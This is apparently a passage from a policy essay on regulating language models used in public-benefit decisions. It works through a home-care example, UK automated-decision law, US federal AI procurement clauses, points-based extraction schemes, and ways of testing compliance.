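The French and EU bans on self-revision cover algorithms that change their own criteria without supervision. They wouldn't apply if a developer replaced a language model with a new version between decisions on two applicants, because people would have made the change.

Replacing a model can also destroy evidence about its past decisions. On 30 September, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November (Zava 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Suppose the authority had used that version to refuse a home-care application on 20 November. If the applicant appealed in December, the authority could no longer rerun the file with a second hospital stay added.

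GSA's clause gives federal buyers some protection. Before replacing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to provide access to the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days if the new model is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access.

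The contractor must also report certain changes within seven days of identifying them, including changes that degrade performance or truthfulness. It might not have to report a new version that rejected more borderline home-care applications, because a stricter model isn't necessarily less accurate. According to Alston & Bird, when GSA consulted on the clause, it asked about changes that covertly affect outputs or decisions while the contractor stays the same.

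A rule written for supplied models should cover any change to the system, including its prompt and settings, whoever makes it. The authority could use one version for each round of decisions and rerun 200 fixed files every night to detect unannounced changes. If a new version decided 3% of files differently, the chance that none of the 200 decisions would change is about 0.2% (0.97²⁰⁰). The authority would first need to know how much the results vary from night to night when the system hasn't changed, or it would mistake that variation for a new version.

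### Systems that never formally decide

A language model can determine the outcome of the home-care case even when an official makes the decision. If it summarises the file and leaves out the visitor's note "back from hospital again", an official who reads only the summary has no reason to look for a second hospital stay. If it drafts a refusal letter, the official can refuse with one click but has to write a new letter to make an award.

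An agency can make disagreement harder still. In 2025, according to James Goodwin and Arvind Salem in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA*, the US housing department received SweetREX, a tool built mainly on Google's Gemini model that recommended which regulations to cut. Staff had to give written reasons for disagreeing with the tool, but not for agreeing with it. The tool was used for decisions about rules, but an authority could easily adopt the same procedure for decisions about people's benefits.

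UK data protection law shows how an official's involvement takes a system outside the rules. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted articles 22A to 22D into the UK GDPR, and they came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Article 22C gives people four safeguards when an organisation takes a significant decision about them solely by automated means:

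- information about the decision
- a chance to make representations
- human intervention
- a way to contest the decision

None of these safeguards requires a readable model. They apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision, so an authority that adds a meaningful human review no longer has to provide them under article 22C.

The home-care authority has a particular reason to involve an official. Article 22B forbids solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, unless the person explicitly consents or a narrow legal exception applies. If an official is involved, neither that restriction nor the article 22C safeguards apply. The applicant may still have other protection. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that many decisions outside these rules are still subject to duties of human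 review and transparency.

This arrangement is reasonable if the official really makes the decision. The act doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision and lets ministers define meaningful involvement by regulation. In LOTI's view, review must be more than a token gesture. For the intelligence services, the act requires only that a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an official who approved every recommendation unread would meet the requirement.

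An inspector could test whether an official is really reviewing a model's recommendations by adding 20 files with plainly wrong recommendations to the official's queue. If the official approved 18 of those recommendations, the review would not be meaningful, however good the written procedure looked. A low rate of disagreement with the model doesn't prove that officials are rubber-stamping, because they should seldom overrule an accurate model.

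A rule could cover summaries and drafts by applying to any model output about the applicant that an official sees before deciding. That would leave out spellcheckers and scheduling software but include harmless search tools, so the duties should be light. The authority might only have to keep the output and link each factual statement to a page in the file.

### What American federal buyers ask for

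The US government buys language models on a large scale, and neither of its two main sets of requirements asks for an interpretable one. The first is memorandum M-26-04, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It implements an executive order against ideological bias in language models. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

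- an acceptable use policy
- summary documents, known as cards, about the model, system or data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased outputs

An agency that wants more can ask about training, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask for features that make the model cite its sources. But OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. An agency that follows this advice usually cannot have outside experts trace a decision through the network. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

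The first draft of GSA's clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was more ambitious. It required contractors to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasoned in steps or retrieved documents had to summarise those steps, explain why it had sent a request to one model rather than another, and link to its sources. GSA published a second draft in June. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, responded with *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), which objected that companies that build other firms' models into their products cannot compel those firms to disclose intermediate steps.

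The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. The formal rulemaking is still to come.

The final version requires a summary of only those intermediate actions that the system performs and records. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract is awarded, the contractor can develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute. Zava quotes the clause's description of the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

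Such a summary could still help the home-care applicant. If the record of retrieved documents showed that the system had never opened the second discharge letter, the applicant would know why the stay was missing. The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests on the system while staff use it, and suspend that use at any time. It helps advocates of testing and appeal more than it helps defenders of the ban.

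The clause also has problems of scope. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, found the boundaries of the June draft's exemptions for "embedded" and "incidental" language models unclear. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) pointed out that the draft didn't define "incidental". The final version applies to purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data. It expressly includes document and productivity tools, so it can cover a chatbot built into a word processor, but people can still argue about what is material.

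#### What a buyer can demand

Goodwin and Salem think the problem comes from how federal agencies buy software. Most AI purchases go through Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products. It requires agencies to buy commercial products where they can, and limits their power to impose terms that aren't customary in the market. So a vendor that doesn't show its training data, weights or audit logs to other customers can usually refuse to show them to the government.

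Agencies also have to justify their decisions in court, and they may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. Goodwin and Salem argue that an agency can't know whether it has complied if a model's reasoning is hidden, and that it needs at least some information about how the developer trained the model. OMB's memoranda bind agencies but apply to vendors only through contract terms, which the rules for commercial purchases restrict. Goodwin and Salem recommend that agencies buy AI for important decisions under Part 15 instead, which is slower but lets them negotiate tailored terms.

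Their diagnosis explains why the final clause so often promises "reasonable" or "best" efforts. Their remedy is limited because Part 15 lets an agency ask for training data but doesn't require vendors to agree. Information about training also wouldn't settle an individual case, because knowing that a model was trained on racist forum posts doesn't show whether the applicant's ethnicity affected a refusal.

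A ban on use avoids part of this difficulty, since an authority can stop using a product without the vendor's consent. It can require disclosure before it uses a model for decisions about people, and go without the model if no vendor agrees. A single local authority might often have to go without, because it has far less bargaining power than the US government.

### Splitting extraction from decision

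A compromise between a ban and unrestricted use is to limit the language model to extracting facts from the file. The applicant confirms those facts, and the decision follows a published points rule. In the home-care case, the authority would use its original points score, and the model would have to cite a page for each entry.

| Entry | What the model extracted | Source | Applicant's reply | Points after correction |
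|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility rating | 3 | Assessment, page 2 | Confirmed | 3 |
| Lives alone | Yes | Application form, page 1 | Confirmed | 2 |
| Hospital stays | 1 | Discharge letter, page 6 | Disputed, with a second discharge letter | 4 |
| Total | | | 8 needed | 9 |

An official checks the second letter, changes the entry to two, and the score rises from seven to nine. The applicant gets care without appealing. The applicant can challenge each part of the decision by disputing an entry with a document, checking the addition, or arguing that the rule is unlawful because it gives too little weight to living alone. Nobody has to explain how the language model found the first discharge letter, because anyone can turn to page 6. The authority can also replace the model without changing the rule, although it should test the new model's extraction first.

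#### Where errors can still enter

Suppose the model gets each of the three entries wrong in 2% of files, and the errors are independent. About 588 in every 10,000 files (1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%) will then contain at least one mistake. If applicants or officials correct the mistakes in 60% of those files, about 235 will still be wrong, though not every mistake will change the result.

The corrections will also be uneven. Applicants have good reason to report a missing hospital stay and little reason to report an extra one, so the authority has to check a sample of entries itself. People who are ill, have dementia or need an interpreter may approve the table without understanding it. The authority shouldn't treat silence as confirmation. An official could phone anyone who doesn't reply and compare the entries with the file.

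A more serious problem is that some entries contain judgments. If an applicant's son sleeps at the house three nights a week, somebody has to decide whether the applicant "lives alone". If the language model decides, part of the decision is still opaque and has only moved into the table. The authority can publish a definition, such as no other adult sleeping there more than two nights a week, and have the model extract the number of nights. But with an entry such as "copes poorly: yes", the points rule would only convert the model's opinion into a score.

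The rule also leaves out any fact that has no entry in the table. If the applicant has stopped cooking and the table has no line for meals, confirming all the entries won't correct the omission.

#### Decisions that do not fit

Some decisions can't be reduced to facts that the applicant confirms. If the law lets an official award care in "exceptional circumstances", that power exists for cases nobody listed in advance, so a points rule that listed them would defeat the power's purpose.

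Credibility is a poor fit for another reason. In an asylum claim, the official may have to decide whether to believe the applicant's account of an arrest, and the applicant's confirmation doesn't settle whether it is true. A language model could list the places where two interviews differ, with page numbers, and the applicant could explain each difference. The official would still have to judge the explanations, and a "credibility score" from the model would hide that judgment.

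The authority could partly accommodate an open standard, such as whether someone "can manage safely at home", by awarding care automatically at eight points and sending everyone below that to an official, who would apply the standard to the whole file. Clear cases would be decided quickly, and no one would be refused by a rule that had missed something important. The cost would depend on how many applicants fell below eight points, and officials would have to avoid treating the score as decisive.

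### Three forms of rule

A legislature could ban certain types of model, ban certain uses, or ban opaque models unless the authority supplies specified evidence. These options differ most in who can check compliance.

| Form of rule | Example for home care | Who could check | How a vendor could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by model type | Only a published points score may decide | Anyone who can read the score, including the applicant | Feed the score an index from an opaque model |
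| Ban by use | No language model may recommend a refusal | Inspectors with access to staff, contracts and logs | Sell the model as a general assistant or summariser |
| Ban unless evidence is supplied | No opaque model without local error rates, a fixed version and a full record | A regulator or independent laboratory able to run tests | Choose easy test files, or change the model after approval |

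A ban by model type is the easiest to check. If only points scores are allowed, an applicant who can't reproduce their total from the published table has evidence of a breach. But checking the total doesn't reveal where the table's point values came from, so the rule has to require a source for each one. The ban may also forbid a better model where a points score performs badly.

A ban on particular uses applies whatever product contains the model, but an inspector has to find out how staff used it. Terminating the NEH grants took only a chat window and a spreadsheet, and the termination letters mentioned neither. Contracts won't show whether staff use their own accounts. An authority could log every assistant on its computers and require officials to declare any model output they used, with penalties for false declarations. Vendors would still have an incentive to describe a tool that ranks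 applicants as one that "organises" their files.

The third form can apply to any technology, because it lists what the authority must show rather than what kind of model it must use. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) already requires US agencies to prepare AI impact assessments. The obvious weakness is that compliance can become paperwork, since a court can easily see that an authority has filed a test report, but not that the vendor chose the easiest files. The regulator should therefore draw the test files at random from the authority's caseload, keep them from the vendor, and run them on the same system that staff use. GSA's clause gives the federal government a similar right to test. The regulator would also need staff who can run these tests, and the power to stop the system when the evidence is out of date.

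#### Paying people to break the rules

Regulators could compare the three rules before any of them affected an applicant. For each rule, they would pay engineers to build 40 systems that broke it while appearing to comply, such as a points score with a disguised frailty index. They would mix these with 40 systems that did comply, then ask inspectors to pick out the violations using only the documents, logs and test access that the rule provided. Forty disguised systems per rule would be enough to distinguish inspectors who caught half of them from inspectors who caught four-fifths. The compliant systems would show how often inspectors rejected lawful systems under each rule.

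A field trial would then randomly assign local authorities to one of the three rules or to current practice for a year. An independent panel, unaware of which rule applied, would count the wrongful refusals and awards in a sample of final decisions, while researchers recorded waiting times, costs and any use of unapproved assistants. The trial would have to compare authorities rather than applicants, because officials in the same office would share habits and software.

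Different rules could do best in the two stages. A ban by model type might let inspectors catch the most violations but also leave more people without care, because authorities would use points scores that omit the information in case notes.
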